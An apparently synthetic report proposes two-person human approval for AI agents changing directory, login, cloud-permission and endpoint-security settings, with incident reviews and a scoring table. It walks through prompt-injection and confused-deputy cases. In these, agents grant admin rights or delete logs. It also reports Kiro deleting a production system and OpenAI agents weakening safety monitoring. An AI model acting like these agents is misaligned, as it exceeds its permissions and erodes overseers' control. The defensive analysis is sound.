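# Two-Person Approval for AI Agent Changes to Identity Systems, Cloud Permissions and Endpoint Security

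## The systems, the agents and the two-person rule

Two-person approval is a security rule that allows a sensitive action only after two authorised people have approved it. Armed forces and banks have used versions of it for decades. It has a new use now that organisations let AI agents administer their computer systems. An agent here is software that uses a language model to plan steps and carries them out through tools and programming interfaces. Under the rule, an agent needs approval from two humans before it can change who can log in, what an account may do in the cloud, or which attacks the security software looks for.

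These settings matter more than most because the rest of an organisation's security depends on them. Someone who controls the login system can log in as any employee, including the one whose job is to repair any damage they cause.

### What each system controls

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory service for company networks. It first shipped with Windows 2000, and many large organisations still run it on their own servers. It holds an entry for every user, computer and group, and the servers that run it, called domain controllers, check passwords and confirm users' identities to other machines. One of its built-in groups, Domain Admins, has administrator rights by default over every computer in the directory. One short command adds an account to that group, and the account can then reset almost any password, read almost any file and create further administrators.

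Okta and Microsoft's Entra ID (called Azure Active Directory until 2023) do a similar job for applications that people reach over the internet. An employee signs in once, and the service then sends a signed statement of her identity to the email system, the payroll site and any other application she opens. Directories and login services of this kind are identity systems. Most of them require a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a prompt on a phone. Because phones get lost, an administrator can reset this second factor, which removes the old phone from the account and lets the user enrol a new one at the next sign-in. If the reset request came from an impostor who already has the password, he can enrol his own phone and sign in as the employee from then on.

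Cloud platforms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) have their own permission system, called cloud identity and access management (cloud IAM). The platform checks every attempt to start a server, read a database or delete a backup against policies, which in AWS are short documents that list permitted and forbidden actions. Administrators attach policies to users or to roles, which are sets of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. AWS supplies a ready-made policy, AdministratorAccess, that allows every action on every resource. If an administrator attaches it to the role used by a minor reporting script, anyone who steals the script's credential can take any action in the account.

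Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, such as CrowdStrike Falcon or Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, runs on laptops and servers and records which programs start, which files they touch and which network connections they open. A central console raises alerts and can cut a machine off from the network. Administrators can add an exclusion, which makes the software ignore a given folder, file or program. They often have a good reason, such as scanning that slows a busy database or an in-house tool that keeps setting off false alarms. But the software will then also ignore a malicious program in an excluded folder. Of the changes described here, an exclusion is probably the hardest to notice afterwards, because its only effect is to prevent alerts, and nobody gains access and nothing stops working.

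### How one change reaches all of them

The systems depend on one another. Suppose a company keeps its staff accounts in Active Directory and uses Okta for sign-in to everything else, with Okta copying the directory's groups at regular intervals. Its servers run on AWS. An administrator has configured AWS to let anyone Okta reports as a member of the group "cloud-admins" take on an administrator role. The same AWS account has a secrets store, which holds the passwords and keys that programs need, including a key to the EDR console. A script uses that key to register new servers and set their protection policies.

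Suppose an agent now adds one account to "cloud-admins". This looks like a routine directory change of the kind help desks make all day. Okta picks up the new member at its next import, and AWS grants the administrator role at the next sign-in. That role can read the secrets store, which holds the key to the EDR console. There, the account's holder can exclude any folder on any server. The EDR product's own list of administrators has not changed, so the team that runs it would find nothing odd there. Many EDR consoles also let an operator run commands on the machines they protect, which usually include the domain controllers, so the chain can lead back to the directory.

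A cross-domain action is a change, or a chain of changes, by one agent that affects more than one of these areas: identity, cloud and endpoint security. ("Domain" here means one of these areas, not an Active Directory domain.) The group change counts because it confers a cloud role, even though the agent wrote to only one system. Such actions are awkward to review. To see what the group change does, a reviewer has to know about the import, the role mapping and the stored key, which three different teams may manage in a large company.

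The company above is invented, but vendors describe the same dependence in their own products. According to Microsoft's *Review suggestions from the Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2026), holders of Entra ID's Security Administrator role can go straight from a suggestion about sign-in rules to the related alerts in Microsoft Defender. This only lets them view the alerts, but it shows that a role in the identity system can give access to the endpoint system. *AI Agents in the Enterprise*, a white paper from the identity company Okta, warns that help desk agents touch Active Directory, ticketing systems, email and several cloud providers, so an attacker who compromises an agent's identity in one of them can reach the others. Okta sells products that address this danger, which is a reason to discount its stronger language, but the mechanism is ordinary. If an agent holds credentials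 for four systems, an attacker can get into all four by compromising that agent alone.

### What agents now do with these systems

Agents in this field range from those that only advise to those that make changes themselves, and Microsoft's Conditional Access optimization agent falls in between. Conditional Access is the part of Entra ID that sets conditions on signing in, such as requiring a second factor or a computer that meets company standards. Microsoft says the agent runs every 24 hours and looks for new users, applications and agent identities that no suitable policy covers. Each run can review up to 300 users and 150 applications. When the agent finds a gap, by default it can create a new policy without approval, but only in report-only mode, in which Entra ID records what the policy would have done at each sign-in and blocks no one. The agent can't change an existing policy until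 an administrator approves the suggestion. Customers can change the default so that even a report-only policy needs an administrator's approval.

The agent also drafts plans for switching a policy on group by group, and Microsoft again leaves the choice of groups, the pace and the deployment to administrators. The agent therefore can't enforce a rule that locks people out without human approval, but one person can give that approval with one click. In a preview feature, the approval may happen in ServiceNow, a widely used system for tracking IT work. The agent opens a change request there, checks its status, and can make the change itself once someone has approved the request.

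Gayton (2026), in *Okta turns Dex AI agent into customer-zero proving ground*, reports that Okta staff bring their requests to the company's own AI agent, Dex, which passes each one to a sub-agent that handles only certain tasks, such as expenses or the IT help desk. Okta passed last year's target of 250,000 saved employee hours and set this year's at 1 million, a figure that also counts ordinary automation. The article draws on an interview that an Okta executive gave at Okta's conference to the outlet's video arm, a paid media partner of the event. It does not report which changes, if any, the help desk sub-agent makes.

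According to Okta's white paper, IT agents reset passwords, grant access to applications and troubleshoot, with connections to Active Directory, cloud identity providers and cloud consoles. They also divide work among sub-agents. One may query Active Directory while another checks cloud permissions, and each inherits the parent agent's elevated privileges without any authorisation of its own. Okta advises requiring human approval through a separate channel, such as a phone notification, for password resets, new access and anything that modifies directory permissions, but it does not specify how many people must approve.

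The most autonomous agents act before anyone approves the change. In July 2026 the security company Blackpoint Cyber released an agent that responds to attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts. *Blackpoint Cyber CEO Says New AI SOC Agent Marks Next Evolution* (Fairfield, 2026) reports the company's claim that it can detect and contain such an attack in as little as 21 seconds. The agent acts on cases in which it has high confidence, including stolen session tokens and "impossible travel", where one account signs in from two places too far apart for a single traveller. The product combines the agent with human oversight, but SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes the containment itself as autonomous. Containment generally means ending an account's sessions, blocking its sign-in or isolating a computer.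 These actions change an identity or endpoint system, and two people could hardly read and assess a request for one in 21 seconds.

None of these accounts describes an agent that appoints domain administrators or writes detection exclusions on its own. The help desk agents in Okta's paper come closest, since they already have the directory and cloud connections that such a change would need. A request to reset a domain administrator's password differs from a request to reset a clerk's only in the name it contains.

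### Where the two-person rule comes from

The best-known version of the rule guards nuclear weapons. An American Minuteman missile launch centre has a crew of two. The codes that authenticate a launch order are kept in a safe with two locks, and each officer can open only one of them. Each officer also has a launch key, and they must turn the keys at the same moment in slots too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre then has to do the same. Air Force policy also requires each of the two to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other, a condition that office versions of the rule tend to leave out. The officers confirm that the order is genuine, but judging whether it is wise is not part of their job.

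Banks adopted a similar rule to guard against fraud and error. Two employees may each know half of a vault's combination. For payments, banks usually use maker-checker, in which one employee, the maker, enters a transfer and another, the checker, compares it with the paperwork and releases it. Bookkeepers had long followed a broader principle, separation of duties, in which different clerks order goods and pay for them, so that a thief needs an accomplice.

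Computer security was slow to take this up. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a paper arguing that research had concentrated on secrecy, which the defence establishment needed, and neglected integrity, which businesses needed. A bank, for example, minds far more if a stranger can alter a balance than if the stranger can read it. A workshop in Massachusetts took up the problem that October. The *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes the paper's proposal as a policy based on separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a change made through a program built to keep the data consistent, such as a bookkeeping program that refuses a debit without a matching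 credit. In Clark and Wilson's model, users can change protected data only by running particular programs they have permission to use on that data, and the person who certifies that a program is sound is not allowed to run it.

That description fits an agent's situation rather well. An agent with a raw administrator credential can write anything anywhere, so its changes are not well-formed transactions even when it behaves well.

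### Dual authorization, separation of duties and multi-factor login

The rule's standard modern wording is in NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies and many companies use. Control AC-3(2) requires dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions, and each organisation lists the ones it covers. According to NIST, "Dual authorization mechanisms require the approval of two authorized individuals to execute." The stated purpose is to reduce the risk from insiders. NIST suggests rotating the duty among people to prevent collusion, and it tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public or environmental safety calls for an immediate response.

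The two approvals must come from "individuals." An agent is not an individual, so its own request does not count as either one.

A related control, CM-5(4), applies dual authorization to changes in selected system components and information, so it fits changes to a directory group or an EDR exclusion even more closely. Like the Air Force condition, its guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, calls for two "qualified" individuals with the skill to judge whether the proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and it holds both accountable.

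Specialists in AI security have begun to borrow AC-3(2). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI laboratories that expect attacks by the most capable states, includes the control. It would require two people for critical operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them, enforced technically by either splitting a cryptographic secret or using a multi-party approval workflow. Its threat model includes a misaligned or compromised AI model as a kind of insider, although this first draft has no measures specific to that threat. The rule applies to people who handle models rather than agents that handle identity systems, but the reasoning about insiders largely carries over because an agent with administrator rights has an insider's access.

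NIST lists dual authorization and separation of duties separately, though people often treat them as the same thing. Under AC-5, the separation control, an organisation identifies duties that different people should hold and sets access rights to match. For example, staff who administer access control should not also administer the audit functions. Each person may still act alone within their own duties. If one engineer manages Domain Admins and a colleague manages the logs, their duties are separate, but the first engineer can still add a domain administrator without anyone's consent. Two engineers who must approve each other's changes have dual authorization, but their duties are poorly separated if both can erase the logs.

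Connecting an agent to several systems can undo separation of duties without anyone deciding to. NIST points out that violations can span several systems, so organisations have to consider all of them together. For example, a company may separate duties by giving the directory, the cloud and the EDR console to three teams. If it then connects one agent to all three, that agent holds all three duties, even if the teams remain separate on the organisation chart.

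Multi-factor login, unlike two-person approval, checks one person twice, with a password and then perhaps a phone or a hardware key, to establish that the person signing in is the account's owner. It does not check whether the owner's next action is sensible, so a bribed or tired administrator can still pass it. An agent working inside a session that the administrator opened never faces the check. Two-person approval still depends on multi-factor login, because if a thief can log in as an approver with a stolen password, both approvals may come from the same person.

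## Why an agent's request needs two human approvers

### Counting the humans

In a bank's maker-checker procedure, one clerk enters a transfer and a second person checks it, so a single approval means two people were involved in the payment. Products that offer two-person approval also tend to count the requester as one of the two. An administrator files a request, a colleague approves it, and the change goes ahead. Microsoft Intune, a cloud service that companies use to manage their laptops and phones, has a feature of this kind. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes it as requiring "a second administrative account's approval", where the first account is the requester's.

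When an agent requests a change and one person approves it, the log shows two accounts, but only one belongs to a human. If a person had made the request, that single approval would have meant that two humans agreed to the change. An organisation that wants two humans behind an agent's change therefore has to require two approvals. This only restores the bank's two-person rule, though it will feel stricter to whoever has to find the second approver.

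An agent usually has a sponsor, the human on whose behalf it works. If she specified the exact change, including the account, the group and the end date, and the agent only entered it, she is effectively the requester and can fairly count as the first person. More often, she states an aim, such as getting a contractor's access working by Monday, and the agent picks the group, which may be one she has never heard of, such as "cloud-admins". She can still serve as one of the two approvers in that case, but only if she reads the actual change before it runs.

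Counting an agent as one of the two people is most dangerous during an attack. Approval products normally stop people from approving their own requests, so a thief with one administrator's account can request a change or approve one, but can't do both for the same change. Now suppose that administrator sponsors an agent with its own account. The thief can tell the agent to request the change, then approve it from the administrator's account. The ban on self-approval doesn't apply because the agent is the recorded requester, so one stolen account is enough and the log looks normal. Barring sponsors from approving their own agents' requests would prevent this, but a single human would still be the only check on an agent that goes wrong without its sponsor's involvement.

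### What a second approver can stop

Requiring two approvers makes it harder to get a change approved with stolen accounts. Suppose, for illustration, that ten people may approve changes, and each has a 1 percent chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least one account that year is about 9.6 percent, and the chance that he gets at least two is about 0.4 percent. Real thefts cluster, because one phishing campaign can catch several colleagues, so the true gain from requiring a second approver is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Under a one-approval rule, adding approvers also increases the risk, because a thief needs only one of their accounts to approve a change.

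A malicious insider does not need to steal credentials. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes an infrastructure engineer who sabotaged his employer, an industrial gas supplier, in November 2023. Investigators found scheduled tasks designed to delete 13 administrator accounts, change the passwords of 301 users, and change the local administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. The criminal complaint does not establish that the tasks worked on every machine. The other administrators found their accounts deleted, and an email demanded 20 bitcoin, then worth about $750,000. A court sentenced the engineer to 32 months in prison in September 2026. Topping compares the case with one at an Iowa school district, where a former IT employee used credentials he had kept to delete accounts, and classes stopped for several hours.

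No agent took part in either case, and a rule covering only agents would not have applied to the engineer, who scheduled the tasks himself through remote desktop sessions. An agent would have given him another way to do it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and published in May 2026, describes a similar scenario. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install patches. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its own permissions allow both. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can exploit. If deleting logs required two approvals, the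 insider would have to get the request past two colleagues.

A second approver may catch an honest mistake that the first one misses. Say an agent proposes an EDR exclusion for a server's whole data drive when the database needs only one folder excluded. The first approver has been getting calls from the database team all week and approves the request immediately. A colleague without that history has a fair chance of questioning why the exclusion covers the whole drive. The evidence on how often second reviewers catch such mistakes is less reassuring than one might hope. Agents will also make some mistakes that human administrators seldom make. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that has the goal of maximising a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots.

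The failure most particular to agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as a support ticket, an email or a log entry. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material as one stream of text. For example, a ticket might state that company policy puts all new contractors in "cloud-admins", and the agent may then request that access and cite the policy as justification. If only one approval is required, the contractor could become an administrator because one busy person missed the false claim. A second approver gives the company another chance to catch it, and a much better one if they check something the agent did not supply, for instance by calling the contractor's manager.

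### What gets past both of them

Approvers can only refuse requests that reach them through the policy gate, which is software outside the agent that decides whether an action runs, waits for approval or fails. If the agent also holds a credential that works directly on the directory, or if a bug lets a request through the gate, requiring more approvals doesn't help. The Australian Signals Directorate describes one design fault in which a system checks permissions once, when the agent starts, and then relies on the stored answer. In its scenario, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, and the agent continues to use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time.

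Two approvers can also be misled in the same way. If each would miss a bad change one time in five, and they err independently, both will miss it one time in 25. But if both read the same summary, written by the same misled agent, they may nearly always make the same mistake. The audit logs may not help them either, because the Australian Signals Directorate points out that they appear legitimate when an attacker works through a trusted agent's identity. Two approvers who conspire will also defeat the rule.

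### The Stryker attack

The best recent example of what one administrator's account can do is the attack on Stryker, a Michigan medical technology company with 56,000 employees and about $25 billion in annual sales. No one has reported that an AI agent was involved. On 11 March 2026, attackers wiped tens of thousands of devices at Stryker. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the company sent home more than 5,000 workers in Ireland, its largest base outside the United States. Handala, a group that the security company Palo Alto Networks links to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed the attack. An employee told the Irish Examiner that people with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones lost the data on those too.

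Attackers usually wipe machines with malware that overwrites the data. In the Stryker attack, according to an anonymous source who spoke to Krebs on Security, they appear to have used Intune's remote wipe command, which lets a company erase a lost laptop. Reddit users who said they worked at Stryker reported being told to uninstall Intune urgently. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a fuller account from an unnamed BleepingComputer source. In that account, the attackers took over an Intune administrator's account, used it to create a new Global Administrator (the most powerful role in Entra ID), and issued the wipe command from the new account. The Intune administrator role does not normally let anyone appoint Global Administrators, so the stolen account probably had additional rights.

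Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) are more general, placing the attack in the company's internal Microsoft environment. They at first reported no malware, but on 23 March Stryker said investigators had found a malicious file that could not spread but let the attackers run commands and hide their activity. The early headlines about an attack without malware were therefore wrong. The account of the wipe may still be right, since the revision does not attribute the erasing to that file. However, the identification of Intune rests mainly on anonymous sources, with some support from what CISA did next.

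The device counts differ widely. Handala claimed more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, while BleepingComputer's source put the number at almost 80,000. Stryker's chief executive told investors that the attack had wiped 40,000 laptops, MedTech Dive reported. His figure covers only laptops, so it is compatible with 80,000 if phones and other machines made up the rest. The attackers had an incentive to exaggerate, and according to TechRadar, investigators found no evidence for their other claim, that they had taken 50 terabytes of data. A total near 80,000 seems the most believable, but it comes from a single unnamed source.

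The damage was serious. MedTech Dive reports that Stryker's ordering, shipping and manufacturing stopped for weeks and that the company did not restore its operations until the first week of April. Its sales grew 2.6 percent in the first quarter, compared with 10 to nearly 12 percent in each quarter of the previous year. Stryker acknowledged that shipping delays had postponed some surgeries using patient-specific implants.

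On 18 March CISA published an alert, with contributions from Microsoft and Stryker, urging organisations to secure the systems that manage their devices. It made three main recommendations. Administrators should have only the permissions they need for daily work, and only over the users and devices they look after. They should log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. Organisations should turn on Intune's Multi Admin Approval, which requires approval from a second administrative account for sensitive actions, such as wiping a device, and for changes to scripts or administrators' roles. CISA added that the same principles apply to other endpoint management software.

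The approval rule would very likely have protected Stryker against an attacker who had stolen one Intune account, since few administrators would approve wiping the whole company's devices. But CISA's wording concerns accounts, and an attacker who can create a Global Administrator may be able to create a second approver. The rule would have stopped that attacker only if adding an approver also required another person's consent. Because adding an approver is an identity change, a company that requires approval only for device wipes is still vulnerable to this attack.

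An agent with the stolen account's rights could send the same commands through the same console just as fast, and the machines would carry them out because the commands would be genuine. The attack is not evidence that agents are likely to do this, or that an approver would notice a subtler request. A company that follows CISA's advice and turns on Multi Admin Approval has two humans behind each wipe, one to request it and one to approve it. But if the company later gives an agent an account that can file wipe requests, the approver is the only human behind the agent's requests, even though no setting has changed.

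### Agents that borrow an engineer's permissions

Published incidents with agents are fewer, and the best-known one on cloud infrastructure is disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AI coding tools had caused at least two outages at AWS. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, one was a 13-hour outage in December that began after Kiro, AWS's AI coding assistant, decided to delete and recreate a system that customers used. AWS had treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them, with the same permissions. In both cases the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

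Amazon rejected most of this. It blamed a misconfigured role and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, which made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon said the disruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. GeekWire adds that it was confined to one region. Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* counts two rebuttals from the company in three weeks. The later one concerned outages on the Amazon.com shop. In it, Amazon said that only one recent incident involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's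 error spread further than it should have.

Amazon may well be right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but that hardly weakens the case for a second approver, whose job is to stop a bad change whether a person or an agent proposed it. By both sides' accounts, a role with too much power allowed the action. Afterwards AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. Amazon describes this as ordinary learning from a small event. The Decoder finds the timing hard to reconcile with the company's claim that user error was the only cause. The Stack pointed out that AWS had not said who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Two humans see each change if the engineer reads what Kiro proposes and a colleague acts as the peer, but only one does if the engineer can count as the agent's peer.

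The Kiro incident was an outage in a billing tool, which is very different from the takeover of a login system. OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026, reported by ABC News, that its agents had weakened the company's own safety monitoring is more relevant to security settings.

### What authorities ask for

No authority discussed here has adopted a rule that two humans must approve an agent's changes to these systems. The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States is the closest in subject. It recommends approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a human's approval as well as agreement among the agents when the stakes are high. It doesn't specify how many humans must approve, so one would be enough.

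The same document is much stricter about where agents should be used at all. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. An organisation that followed this advice would not give an agent access to its administrator groups. Given what help desk and incident response agents already do, many organisations clearly will not follow it, and they must decide how many approvers to require.

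Agreement among several agents is a poor substitute for a second human approver, because agents built on the same model and reading the same ticket are likely to fall for the same planted sentence. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that one compromised agent can exploit the mechanisms by which agents reach consensus, and it describes agents that accept another agent's invented output as true. Several agents can still check a request in seconds and don't get bored, so their agreement seems useful for filtering out bad requests before a human sees them.

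The SL5 draft standard for AI laboratories, which adopts NIST's dual authorization control, requires two people. Thiergart and colleagues argue that a private company should not let any one employee act alone because it cannot vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. When an operation involves a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, at least one of the two people must hold the highest of the standard's five levels of clearance. Thiergart and colleagues would still let AI models write and run research experiments without full human review, provided the experiments run in confined environments away from the weights. A similar division seems sensible for identity systems, where an agent could experiment freely in a test directory and need the two approvals only to change the real one.

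European law has the clearest example of requiring two people to approve what software proposes, though in an unrelated field. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face on a camera to a name on a list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The software that proposes the match does not count as one of the two. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

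Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems in amendments called the Digital Omnibus, so operators of these systems should check the amended text for the date. Article 14(5) does not cover agents that administer computer systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act does not define an agent and that its duties depend on what a system does and whom it affects. In the paper's table of common agent types, coding agents that work on cloud infrastructure fall under the Act's transparency rules, while recruitment agents fall under its high-risk rules. A company deciding how to guard Okta or Active Directory can therefore use Article 14(5) as a precedent but is not bound by it.

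### Whether one human is enough

Many organisations will settle for one approver, and they have decent reasons. Unlike a bank clerk, who can be careless or corrupt, an agent can check every request against written policy before filing it and attach its working. One alert person reading that may do better than two bored ones. Responsibility is also clearer with a single name on the decision, because two approvers can each assume that the other has checked properly. A second approver also adds work. An agent that files 40 requests a day would need 80 reviews, and with that many to do, people will start to skim. Microsoft requires only one administrator's approval for its Conditional Access agent to change an existing policy. The effort of a second review might be better spent on narrower permissions and stronger logins, two of the three things CISA recommended after Stryker.

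The weakest argument for requiring only one human approver is that the agent has already checked its own request. If planted text has misled the agent, both the request and its justification come from that text, so the justification doesn't give the approver an independent second opinion. The agent's checking also doesn't protect against a stolen approver account, because the thief can ask the agent to propose a change and then approve it.

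The worries about attention and shared responsibility are better founded, because a second approver who agrees to everything adds no protection. But requests differ in how much attention they need. Almost anyone who glances at a command to wipe every laptop in the company will refuse it, while assessing a group change that confers a cloud role takes real knowledge. The sensible response to 80 readings a day is to require two approvals for far fewer actions and use narrower permissions and single approvals for the rest. Narrower permissions can't replace the second approver entirely, because running the company's systems requires an account that can appoint administrators and wipe machines.

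One human approver is enough when a mistake is soon obvious and a colleague can reverse it, as with a sign-in policy in report-only mode. A second is needed when one deceived or dishonest person could give an intruder control of the whole organisation. Nobody can reverse a wipe, and an intruder who is a domain administrator for ten minutes can create several other ways in before being removed.

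## Deciding which actions need two approvers

Two people can't review everything an agent does. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the login-standards body OpenID Foundation, points out that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, and concludes that requiring human approval for every action is impossible. Intune's approval feature applies only to certain kinds of change, yet CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) still lists delays for administrators among the feature's risks. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions need two approvers, and it should write the choice down before any request arrives. A policy that covers "anything sensitive" leaves the choice to whoever is on duty or to the agent, and an agent following a planted instruction may describe its request as routine.

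### Listing what the agent can change

The list of actions that need two approvers should start from the agent's credentials. A product sold as a password-reset assistant may hold a credential that can also edit groups, and an attacker who takes over the agent can use every permission that credential carries. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal et al., 2026) proposes a standard record of what a bank's agent may do. Each record covers one deployment, with its particular tools and credentials, because the same product poses a different risk in a test environment with read-only access. If the agent can pass work to a second agent, the record also covers what the second may do on its behalf. New tools or wider credentials can void the record, and they should also prompt a review of the list.

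Vendors have done part of this work. AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* sorts the actions in each service into five classes: List, Read, Tagging, Write and Permissions management. List and Read actions change nothing, so they don't need two approvers. Permissions management is close to a ready-made list of the actions that affect who has access, but it leaves out network controls and changes to tags, the labels that companies attach to servers and roles. Some companies grant access according to tags, so an agent that edits a tag there may be granting permissions.

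Okta and Microsoft each publish a list of actions for which administrators may have to prove their identity again. Okta's *Protected actions in the Admin Console* includes assigning administrator roles, adding an outside identity provider, creating an API token (a credential for programs) and changing sign-in policies. Microsoft's list includes changes to Conditional Access policies and to trust settings between organisations, as well as the permanent deletion of accounts and groups. Both lists also include changes to the protection feature itself. They are good sources of candidates for two-person approval, although the features themselves only recheck the same administrator.

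Each entry on the list should describe an action, its target and how much it affects. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a paper on when small language models should hand a step to a larger one, assigns risk tiers this way, so a delete command limited by a filter can rank below the same command without one. In a directory, "reset a password" needs at least two entries, one for clerks' passwords and one for administrators' passwords.

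### Scoring each action

Four questions cover most of what matters about a change to these systems. Each gets a score from 1 to 3.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the change affect directly? | One person, machine or resource, or nothing yet | A team or a modest batch | The whole organisation, or a batch above a set threshold |
| Reversibility: can staff undo it? | Yes, within minutes, by a method they have tested | Yes, but it takes hours or something minor is lost | No, or an intruder could create other ways in before they do |
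| Power: who gains access? | Nobody, or someone who gets what all colleagues in the same job have | Someone gains ordinary data or one ordinary account | Someone gains administrator rights or a route to them |
| Detection and approval: does it weaken either? | No | Slightly, for one file or one machine | Widely, or it touches the logs or the approval system |

An action needs two approvers if it scores 3 on either "power" or "detection and approval". It also needs two if its scores on reach and reversibility add up to 5 or more. An action that scores 1 on everything can run automatically, and all other actions need one approver.

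In the earlier example, an agent adds an account to "cloud-admins". The change scores 1 for reach because it affects one group membership, and 1 for detection because it leaves detection alone. It scores 3 for power, and 3 for reversibility because an intruder could use the new role to create more accounts. The average is 2, the middle of the scale, even though the change can lead to control of every server.

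*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) avoids this problem by letting the highest score decide. It rates whole agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, and a single 3 puts an agent in the top tier. An agent that works across domains gets a 3 for system reach, so every agent with access to both a directory and a cloud account would be in the top tier. That may be the right rating for the agent, but it doesn't distinguish the agent's dangerous actions from its routine ones. The method here scores actions instead, and a single 3 decides the result only for power and for detection and approval. Reach and reversibility are considered together because a high score on just one of them is often tolerable. For example, a new logo on the sign-in page reaches everyone but takes a minute to undo, while permanently deleting a trainee's account can't be undone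 but affects only that trainee.

The Australian Signals Directorate would also include likelihood in an action's score. That makes sense for accidents, but an attacker who controls an agent will choose rare and damaging actions, and a likelihood based on normal use would lower the scores of those actions.

The cut-offs are judgement calls, so an organisation should test them on a few months of old change requests before relying on them. Two people should score each action separately. If the two disagree about a listed action, it probably covers two different actions and needs splitting.

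### The four levels

At the automatic level, the agent can act without approval up to a quota, and the policy gate records its actions. At the next level, one human who did not instruct the agent must read the change and approve it. At the two-approver level, two humans must approve the change, and the agent's sponsor can be one of them only if she reads the change itself.

The last level is "never by an agent." It covers any change, whatever its score, that would let an agent loosen its own limits: changes to its permissions, the approval rules, the list of approvers, the emergency administrator accounts and the audit logs. Human administrators can still make these changes, preferably in pairs, but the policy gate rejects an agent's request even if someone is willing to approve it. Staff rarely need to make these changes, so barring agents from them adds little work. Hsu and colleagues want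 forbidden actions on shared agent platforms to be unavailable in software rather than just prohibited by policy. The same should hold here, because an instruction not to touch the logs is only text in the language model's input and can't block the action.

Microsoft comes close to publishing a list of access that agents may never have. Entra ID prevents agent identities from holding the Global Administrator, Privileged Role Administrator and User Administrator roles. It also prevents them from receiving certain broad permissions, such as the one to edit every user account, even if an administrator consents. Microsoft's reason is that many powerful functions were designed for a human administrator acting with careful intent. An organisation still needs its own list, because Microsoft's is incomplete. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) tested 1,041 permissions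 and found that Microsoft blocked 97 of them for agents but allowed some powerful ones. Microsoft's limits also cover only what an agent's identity may hold, so they don't stop an agent from requesting a change that a separate program makes after humans approve it.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks whatever a deny rule covers, then allows whatever an allow rule covers, and sends the rest to a human. This order prevents a carelessly broad allow rule from overriding a ban. Actions that nobody has scored, including those a vendor has just added, should go to two approvers until somebody scores them. According to the same paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are a burden to maintain. A few dozen entries per system is probably about right.

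### Example levels for common actions

The table lists the scores in the same order as the questions: reach, reversibility, power, then detection and approval. They are for a mid-sized company and will differ elsewhere.

| System | Action | Scores | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Directory | Disable a departed employee's account | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Automatic | Staff can re-enable it in seconds, provided the personnel record confirms the departure |
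| Active Directory | Reset a clerk's password | 1, 2, 2, 1 | One approver | An impostor would gain one ordinary account |
| Active Directory | Add an account to Domain Admins | 1, 3, 3, 1 | Two approvers | The holder controls every computer in the directory |
| Active Directory | Apply a group policy at the top of the directory | 3, 3, 3, 3 | Two approvers | One file of settings can change every machine below it |
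| Okta | Give an employee an application her whole department uses | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Automatic | She gets only what her colleagues have |
| Okta | Reset a clerk's second factor | 1, 2, 2, 1 | One approver | The approver can phone the clerk first |
| Okta | Reset a super administrator's second factor | 1, 3, 3, 1 | Two approvers | An impostor could take over the whole login service |
| Okta | Add an outside identity provider | 3, 3, 3, 1 | Two approvers | Okta would accept another service's word about who is signing in |
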